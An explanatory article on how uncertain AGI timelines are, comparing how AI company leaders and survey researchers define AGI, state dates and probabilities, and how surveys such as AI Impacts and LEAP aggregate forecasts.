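# How uncertain AGI timelines are, and how company forecasts compare with those of experts

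## What does a date for AGI claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. A timeline is someone's view of when such AI will arrive. Leaders of AI companies often say AGI is a few years away, while the median researcher or professional forecaster gives a date at least a decade later.

Part of that gap is real disagreement about the technology. Part of it arises because people use "AGI" for several different events and reduce an uncertain belief to a single year in different ways. A listener who hears "AGI by 2030" cannot tell how capable the machine has to be, whether anyone outside the laboratory will be able to use it, or how likely the speaker thinks AGI by then is.

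### Definitions

The best-known definition of AGI comes from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This economic threshold is loose, because the charter leaves open whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, and whether the work of electricians and nurses is included. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published this year emphasize AGI less than the charter did.

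Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities" that people have. Replacing OpenAI's "most" with "all" could add many years to a forecast. A machine that wrote excellent software and legal briefs but could not learn from its past mistakes might meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet his.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents to ignore anything where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Read literally, "every task" still includes plumbing and surgery, so HLMI requires good robots as well as good reasoning.

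*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a more detailed definition. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments). Its definition requires AGI to be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But the institute asked when more than half the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. A footnote also gives a stricter definition, in which the system outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

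*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, with no economic criterion. It measures this with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of how human mental abilities group together, and each ability counts for a tenth of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

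A straight line through those two points would reach 100% around 2029, but three of the ten abilities show no trend to extrapolate. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things, and the scores for memory retrieval and speed did not change. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the scores listed no model later than GPT-5 in August 2026, so a year of newer systems has no score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, criticizes the wording for leaving unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score does not directly predict automation, so a date for reaching 100% could not be read as a date for mass unemployment.

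If the bar is low enough, AGI already exists. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of the 103 researchers in an October 2026 poll said that AGI exists. The pollsters defined it as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The poll is small, but those respondents plainly mean something different by AGI than Hassabis does.

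### Capability, deployment and economic change

Even forecasters who agree on what AGI is could be dating different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank RAND, separates three events that forecasts tend to combine. First, a capability comes into existence, probably inside the company that built it, and perhaps before anyone can demonstrate it conclusively. Firms then build it into products and daily work. Eventually, its effects appear in productivity, employment or the balance of military power.

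AI researchers mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its economic effects. In Sarma and colleagues' example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. LEAP's definition falls between the two, because it requires the system to be commercially available. Some forecasters instead predict when *transformative AI* will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

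People also disagree about how long the delays last. Sarma and colleagues point to the electrification of American factories, where, on their reading of economic historians, productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after adoption began. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users within two months. That contrast is weaker than it seems, because the number of users measures deployment, not economic change as factory productivity does. Millions of people can use a chatbot long before their employers reorganise any work around it.

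Language models did the primary drafting of the RAND report. Human researchers directed and checked the work but missed some errors, including one about this distinction.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In October 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 1,714 answers about HLMI combined into a 50% chance by 2047, and the 774 answers about full automation of labour combined into a 50% chance by 2116.

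Grace and colleagues put the same instruction in both of the survey's definitions: "Think feasibility, not adoption." This wording rules out Sarma and colleagues' description of full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Such a requirement would easily explain the gap.

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, so a consistent forecaster should give nearly the same date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by tasks, and full automation of labor, which is defined by occupations. In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers put full automation more than sixty years later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they suggest some possible reasons. Before dating full automation, respondents had to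 date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a particular job, such as a surgeon's, may have led them to give a later date for full automation. The instructions also differed, since only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

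The preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists more possible explanations. Respondents might count physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or might consider adoption despite the instruction not to. The second mistake would be somewhat understandable, because AI Impacts (2022) defined full automation in its questionnaire as something machines *could* do, but then asked how likely it was that it "will happen" within 10, 20 or 50 years.

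The gap between the two forecasts has narrowed a little, but it is still 56 years. In the newest survey round, from December 2024, the forecast was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that other people cite the HLMI date far more often than the full-automation date. He pools the two questions and uses a different way of averaging, which gives a median of 2073. Pooling is a defensible compromise, and he claims only moderate confidence in it. But if both questions describe the same event, at least one set of answers is badly off, and pooling can't reveal which. Anyone who quotes 2047 alone as "what AI researchers think" leaves out the full-automation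 date, which is 69 years later.

Professional forecasters' estimates also depend on the definition used. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* summarises a tournament on existential risks in which superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI to substitute fully for human labour or have a comparably profound effect.

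The format of a question matters too, even when the definition stays fixed. Half the researchers in the 2023 survey named the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and for HLMI their 50% point came out 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for given years, and theirs came out 34 years away. (Sarma and colleagues put such effects at ten to 15 years, which is too low for this survey.)

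### One belief, several dates

A considered belief about when AGI will arrive is a *probability distribution*, which gives some chance to 2027, some to 2028 and so on, perhaps with a remainder for "never". The *median* is the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival. Other *percentiles* work the same way, so the 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance. The *mode* is the most likely date. The *mean* is the average of all the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities.

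The median, mode and mean are the same on a symmetric curve with one peak, but AGI timelines are skewed because the wait cannot be shorter than zero and can be very long. In the raw answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that Adamczewski tabulates, the median reply was 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A few people gave such long waits for a 90% chance that the mean reply to that question was about 457,000 years.

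A lognormal distribution has this lopsided shape. The logarithm of the waiting time follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). If someone's forecast in December 2026 is lognormal, with a median wait of 8 years and σ = 1, the mode is 8 × e^(−σ²), or 2.9 years, and the mean is 8 × e^(σ²/2), or 13.2 years. The 10th and 90th percentiles are 8 × e^(±1.28σ).

| Summary of the belief | Years from December 2026 | Date | Chance that AGI has arrived by then |
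|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2.2 | early 2029 | 10% |
| Mode | 2.9 | late 2029 | 16% |
| Median | 8 | end of 2034 | 50% |
| Mean | 13.2 | early 2040 | 69% |
| 90th percentile | 28.8 | late 2055 | 90% |

This person can tell a journalist "as early as 2029", a survey "about 2035" and a colleague "about 2040" without lying or changing their mind. Late 2029 is the most likely arrival time on their curve, yet they think there is an 84% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then.

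The width of the curve matters as much as its middle. Cutting σ to 0.5 while keeping the 8-year median lowers the chance of AGI within three years from 16% to about 2.5%, and the chance of waiting longer than 29 years from 10% to about 0.5%. More uncertainty around the same median makes both very early and very late arrival more likely, so not knowing when AGI will arrive is a poor reason to relax.

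The lognormal example assumes that AGI comes eventually, but LEAP's forecast allows for the possibility that it doesn't. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the headline date of 2050 is the median year if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (80% × 50%), not 50%. This figure is approximate because it combines medians of separate answers.

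A survey's curve also mixes each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, the middle half of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He advises against reporting only the median and suggests giving two points instead, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Whether to trust any of these probabilities depends on the forecaster's *calibration*. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration takes many predictions with known outcomes, but AGI can arrive for the first time only once. The person in the example gave a 24% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2030 and a 14% chance that it would not arrive by the end of 2050. Either outcome would show little about their judgement, so the evidence has to come from their record on other predictions.

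### Forecasts, targets, possibility claims and scenarios

A *forecast* gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, so it can later count for or against the person who made it. Many dated statements about AGI are not forecasts in this sense. OpenAI's charter contains the basic elements of one. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-minded rival that comes close to AGI first. It gives as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which amounts to a median less than two years away.

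A *target* is a date by which an organisation intends to achieve something. Managers can set a target they privately expect to miss, because a demanding date concentrates effort. A target is therefore good evidence of what the organisation plans, but weaker evidence of how likely it is to succeed by that date.

A *possibility claim* is a claim that AGI could arrive by some date, with no probability attached. The person in the example could honestly make one about December 2027, even though they give AGI only a 2% chance of arriving by then. Such claims are nearly impossible to get wrong, because a speaker who said only that AGI could arrive by a date is not contradicted if it doesn't.

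A *scenario* is a detailed account of how events might unfold. Its writers may choose it because it is plausible and serious enough to prepare for, whether or not it is the most likely outcome. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI forecasts this way, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan while still disagreeing about how likely it is.

These statements can easily become different kinds of claims as people repeat them. When a headline writer turns "AGI could arrive by early 2029" into "expert expects AGI by early 2029", the probability attributed to the person in the example rises from 10% to over 50%, even though their belief hasn't changed.

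## What timelines do AI company leaders give?

In 2026, AI company leaders' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from "already here" to about 2029. They did not all mean the same thing by AGI, and hardly any gave a probability for their estimate.

### OpenAI

Sam Altman has brought his date forward by about two years. In an interview that Bloomberg published in January 2025, he said AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term that ends in January 2029. This is a vague forecast, since "probably" implies only that the chance is above 50%. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he told TIME (Heath, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, 2026) that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year.

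The second statement is also a forecast, but Altman is the judge of it, because it depends on whether he considers the system AGI. Infobae reports that he cares most about the ability to produce knowledge that nobody had before, and that he expected Astra to be OpenAI's first model to invent new things in a way that matters. Outsiders can still argue about whether a particular proof counts as new.

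Altman has also criticised the term AGI. In the Bloomberg interview he said it had "become a very sloppy term", according to the newsletter enlightenedspectator. Within days of the TIME interview's publication, he told a podcast that AGI was at best "a very poorly defined term" and that he had been about to call it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to a newspaper report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. OpenAI's internal scale of progress has five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, and none of them is labelled AGI.

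Altman has also given timelines for *superintelligence*, which usually means AI far more capable than any person. Fortune (2025) reports that he had thought it possible "in a few thousand days". Two thousand days is about five and a half years, and three thousand is more than eight. In February 2026 he said at a summit in India that it could come within two years, according to an NDTV round-up that treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing. Both statements are about when superintelligence could arrive, and neither gives a date for AGI.

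Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, moved his AGI timeline from "soon" to "now" within a few months. In spring 2026 he said "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there" and called it "extremely clear" that AGI would come "within the next couple years". R&D World interprets the percentage as the industry's progress toward AGI. In August, Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, put the company at about 80%.

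These figures are estimates of progress towards AGI, not of the chance of reaching it. They don't imply a date, because nobody knows how long the rest will take. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so if it had covered 80% of the distance at a steady pace by August 2026, the remaining 20% would take until about spring 2029. To meet Altman's date of the end of 2026, it would have to cover that 20% several times faster. Infobae also points out that there is no agreed scale on which a company could be 80% of the way to AGI.

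When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

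Brockman's September claim looks early by the standard he set in the spring. He said then that AGI would still be "jagged", meaning much better at some things than others, but would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. Those are strong results for 2026, but they don't show that Astra can reliably do almost any computer task.

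It is also hard to check against OpenAI's official definition, which concerns economically valuable work. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) notes that the company published no Astra score for GDPval, its own test of such work across 44 occupations. The article also lists three OpenAI tests for AGI: the charter's wording, a $100 billion profit threshold that journalists reported was in its 2023 contract with Microsoft, and Brockman's personal judgement. A company could pass any one of these tests without passing the others.

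OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is the company's best-known date, but it is a target rather than a forecast. Meeting it would not amount to AGI under most definitions, because a system could do excellent AI research and still be unable to do other work, such as accounting.

OpenAI might also miss the target on purpose, even if it has the technical means to reach it, if it follows an essay it published on 30 November 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the essay, credited to Altman, Brockman and the company, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also calls for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work.

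Altman made his latest public prediction the next day, at a conference run by Amazon's cloud business. He said that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He also said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of. Business Standard's report includes no date for AGI, and it would be hard to judge in 2028 whether expectations had "totally changed".

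### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has said that AI will be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. He has also given a looser forecast, which NDTV reports as not much later than 2027, with AI "eventually" better than all humans at everything. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that Amodei predicted two to three years at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, which means between January 2027 and January 2028.

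These forecasts don't include probabilities, and small differences in their wording will soon matter. If no such system exists at the end of 2027, "by 2026 or 2027" will be wrong, but "not much beyond 2027" could still prove right. "Almost everything" is also open to dispute, because there is no set limit on exceptions.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that it happens later or never. This milestone is different from AGI, because an AI could design and train a better model without being able to run a kitchen or win a court case. It would therefore be wrong to report Clark's figure as a 60% chance of AGI by 2028.

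Anthropic's formal documents are more cautious about dates. The company filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and the filing discusses *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly produces better AI. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned earlier in the year, without naming a date, that AI can't do this yet but that it could come sooner than people are ready for.

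In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. It would be misleading to quote any one statement as "Anthropic's timeline", because Amodei has made a forecast, Clark has given a probability, and the company has a plan and an undated warning.

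### Nvidia and xAI

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says AGI has already arrived. He first said so to the podcaster Lex Fridman in spring 2026. By the test he used then, an AI agent would qualify if it created an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away", R&D World reports. Few people who worry about AGI or look forward to it have a test this modest in mind. Huang gave 100,000 such agents a 0% chance of building a company like Nvidia.

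Huang repeated the claim in September when Astra came out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus thinks Astra meets one or two of the ten points in his own definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Brockman welcomed Huang's post and said the AGI era had begun "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". If three successive models are equally good candidates, the term "AGI" doesn't mark a clear threshold.

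Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come within two years, a deadline that passed in April 2026.

### Hassabis, from 2036 to 2029

Demis Hassabis handed over the daily management of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and now chairs it. His forecasts are useful to track over time because he has given dates for AGI often and defines it more strictly than the other leaders. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) compares two of his statements. At Davos in January 2026, he said AGI was "5 to 10 years away", which means between 2031 and 2036. At Stanford around the end of May, he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year".

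In April, Hassabis called AGI within five years very likely and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. In May, after Google's annual developer conference, he told the news site Axios 2029 or 2030. In October, he told the Wall Street Journal's magazine that he was "updating nearer and nearer", in an interview available as Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He now expects AGI within two to three years, which means between late 2028 and late 2029.

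That whole October window falls before the earliest date he gave in January. The middle of his range moved from mid-2033 to 2030 in about four months, and then to spring 2029 in another five. But his dates haven't always moved closer. In June 2025 he was already talking about AGI letting people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). Six months later he was back to five to ten years, so part of the 2026 shift was a return to a year he had named before.

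The wording of Hassabis's definition has changed little. In January he wanted a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have, including the creativity to come up with something like general relativity or a new genre of art. In October he still wanted the full cognitive range of the human brain. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes his suggested test, which is whether an AI could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what people knew in 1901. The only requirement he may have loosened is physical ability. In January he explicitly included physical intelligence, and said robotics was "still way off". If "cognitive range" no longer includes an athlete's control of their body, that could explain some of the change in his date.

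New evidence probably explains more of the change in his date. In May he pointed to *agents*, AI systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. "We can see agents really happening now," he told Axios, according to NDTV. Agents did improve quickly in 2026, so we should expect his date to have moved at least a little. But that progress has little to do with the gap he described in January, when he said that systems able to solve mathematical problems were "nowhere near" making discoveries like Einstein's. In April he still listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Better agents support an earlier date for AGI as he defines it only if those problems also look easier than they did in January.

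The audience changed too. At Davos, the interviewer had just told Hassabis that Altman wished everybody could agree that AGI had already "whooshed by". Hassabis replied "absolutely not", and said nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term. Someone arguing that AGI hasn't arrived will naturally stress how much is missing. In May, according to Tom's Guide, he acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He was explaining his tone, and that doesn't mean he also moved his dates earlier. Still, a speaker with that purpose is likely to lean towards the early end of what he believes.

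"Updating nearer and nearer" is a slightly odd thing for a forecaster to say, because a forecaster who expects the next revision to go in the same direction as the last should make it now. Several real surprises in a row can produce the same pattern, and 2026 had plenty. But in that case his January range was too narrow, and he should have given more weight to dates before 2031. Marcus prefers the January forecast and expects no AGI this decade.

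### How far the leaders disagree

| Speaker and date of statement | Claim | What would count | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, September 2026 | "AGI has arrived" | Undefined; in spring, an agent whose app is briefly worth $1 billion | Claim about the present |
| Brockman, September 2026 | "For me personally, I do think we're there" | His own judgement | Claim about the present |
| Brockman, spring 2026 | AGI "within the next couple years" | Uneven AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer | Forecast, near certain |
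| Altman, August 2026 | AGI before the end of 2026 | A system he would consider AGI | Forecast, no probability |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI probably by January 2029 | Unclear | Forecast, above 50% |
| Altman, February 2026 | Superintelligence could come within two years | Unclear | Possibility claim |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Two to three years | Better than almost all humans at almost everything | Forecast, no probability |
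| OpenAI, for March 2028 | An automated AI researcher | AI that does an AI researcher's work | Target |
| Clark, 2026 | Roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | AI that builds its successor without human involvement | Forecast with a probability |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Recursive self-improvement could come sooner than people are ready for | AI that produces better AI | Possibility claim, no date |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Two to three years | The full cognitive range of the human brain | Forecast, range without a probability |

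AI company leaders with stricter definitions of AGI give later dates for it. Huang would count an AI that could make a short-lived app, and he says AGI is here. Brockman's standard in the spring was a system with uneven abilities that could use a computer, and by September he thought it had arrived. Amodei defines AGI as AI that is better than humans at almost everything and expects it in about 2027. Hassabis defines it as AI with every human cognitive ability and expects it in 2028 or 2029. With so few people, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the leaders disagree less about how fast AI is improving than their dates make it seem.

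AI company leaders disagree less than they did in January 2026. Amodei's forecast of 2027 was then nine years earlier than the latest date in Hassabis's range. By October, the leaders' forecasts spanned about three years, from Huang's to Hassabis's. All of these fall about two decades before 2050, the date given by LEAP's median expert.

None of these people has published a full probability distribution for AGI. Clark's figure is the only explicit probability in the table, and it is for an event other than AGI. Hassabis gives ranges, but it is unclear how likely he thinks AGI is to arrive within them.

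If "two to three years" covers the middle 80% of a lognormal distribution, the lopsided curve from the earlier example, then the median wait is about 2.4 years, σ is 0.16, and the chance of waiting more than five years is about three in a million. Even if the range covers just the middle half, that chance is still below 1%. But in January, five years was the shortest wait he gave. It is unlikely that he became that sure in nine months, so "two to three years" is probably his best guess, with his real uncertainty much greater.

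Comparing leaders with other forecasters therefore means assigning them a probability. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the leaders' view as AGI in two to five years. Its comparison table lists them as giving a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, as of January 2025, and marks their definition of AGI as unclear. The 25% is presumably the reviewer's interpretation of what the leaders said. Treating their dates as medians, or as the most optimistic dates they thought defensible, would produce a different number from the same interviews.

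## What timelines do researchers and forecasters give?

Unlike most company leaders, researchers and forecasters usually attach probabilities to their dates. In recent forecasts, the date by which they see a 50% chance of AGI or something close to it mostly falls between the early 2030s and the late 2050s, leaving aside forecasts of full automation of labour. The dates vary partly because survey teams asked different people, worded their questions differently and combined the answers in different ways.

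### AI Impacts' surveys

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, asking AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the latest round in September 2026.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Wait for HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
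| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

(Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, first gave that year's HLMI date as 2059.)

Researchers brought their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward by 13 years in the fourteen months after the 2022 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. They had barely changed it in the six years before that survey. AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022. But Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so most of the shift was probably a real change in researchers' views.

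In the same surveys, researchers' forecast date for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Researchers also forecast when AI would be able to do narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average date moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of them it moved later.

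Researchers expected most of those tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. It is still hard to explain why the HLMI date moved by 13 years when the task dates moved by only one. Respondents may now expect a shorter gap between automating tasks like laundry and automating everything else. Or the HLMI date may be unreliable because respondents have so little to base it on.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they began working in it, then extending that pace into the future. The median projection was 2042, 19 years after the 2023 survey. This method ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. However, HLMI also requires the slowest areas to reach human level, so using the median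 area makes the estimate too early.

### Who answers

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors, and 2,778 (15%) took part in its survey. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest round and got 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says the team pays respondents, sends many reminders and keeps the invitation vague. In 2023 the team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and in every survey up to 2023 they expected HLMI sooner than researchers who had studied in North America. A more representative sample would therefore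 give a slightly earlier date.

Sarma and colleagues warn of a bias in the other direction, since the field may attract people who are optimistic about its potential. Better sampling can't remove that bias because it would affect the whole profession, not only survey respondents.

The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample. This could make the survey's forecast date later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. This is weak evidence that the two groups' timelines differ, because the sample was tiny and someone can expect AGI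 soon without expecting explosive growth to follow.

AI Impacts also published the 2042 date more than 18 months after respondents gave their answers, which predate all the systems of 2025 and 2026. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates, and the 2023 paper notes that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

### Turning answers into a date

Nobody in these surveys draws a full probability curve. Each respondent gives three points, and the analysts do the rest in two steps.

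Grace and colleagues begin by fitting a curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. The median replies in 2023 were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years comes close, giving 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 53. The curve also gives probabilities that respondents never stated, such as a 24% chance within 10 years. Gamma curves always rise towards 100%, so they can't represent the view that AGI may never arrive.

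The analysts then average everyone's curves, year by year. If F₁(t) is the chance that the first respondent gives to HLMI by year t, and so on for n respondents, the pooled curve is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Averaging probabilities has a big advantage over averaging dates, because one person who answers "a million years" can't drag the result into the far future.

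Averaging the forecasts, however, gives a confident minority a lot of influence. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 33% and the median is 10%. Both are reasonable summaries, but the mean treats disagreement between researchers as part of the uncertainty, while the median is the middle researcher's estimate. Adamczewski stresses that fitting and pooling both require judgement calls like this one.

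The question format had an even clearer effect in 2023. The published date of 2047 combines results from the two formats described earlier. Those results were 17 years apart, a larger difference than the 13-year change since the previous survey.

This problem affects the trend less than it affects the date. AI Impacts used both formats in every round, and even the format that tends to give later dates produced a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined answers did in 2022.

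Readers can also mistake a precise average for agreement. Individual researchers still disagreed widely in 2023, even though the 95% confidence band that Grace and colleagues published around the pooled curve was narrower than in 2022. They explain that the band narrowed because more people took part, which made the estimate of the average more precise.

### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, is newer and surveys its members every month. They include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, as well as a sample of the public. The eighth wave, which included the AGI question, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

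The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

Multiplying by 0.8, which put the experts' overall chance by 2050 at roughly 40%, also gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057, which is the overall median.

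LEAP's date is later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet. Unlike AI Impacts' HLMI, LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work or be cheaper than people. LEAP's panellists also answered 16 months later, after a lot of rapid progress. If the two groups shared the same beliefs, LEAP's date should be earlier.

LEAP requires AGI to be on sale and to have convinced most of the panel, which could add a few years. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the samples and the form of the questions. So a ten-year difference between two surveys doesn't show that one group is more optimistic about the technology.

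Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds more than experts have. In the follow-up to the tournament on existential risks, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. LEAP's superforecasters now give roughly 40% by 2047. The older definition of AGI was stricter, but that probably doesn't explain the whole change. They had reason to update, since Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated recent progress.

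The eighth wave also repeated a question from the panel's first wave, in summer 2025, about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but hardly changed for the public. Of all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

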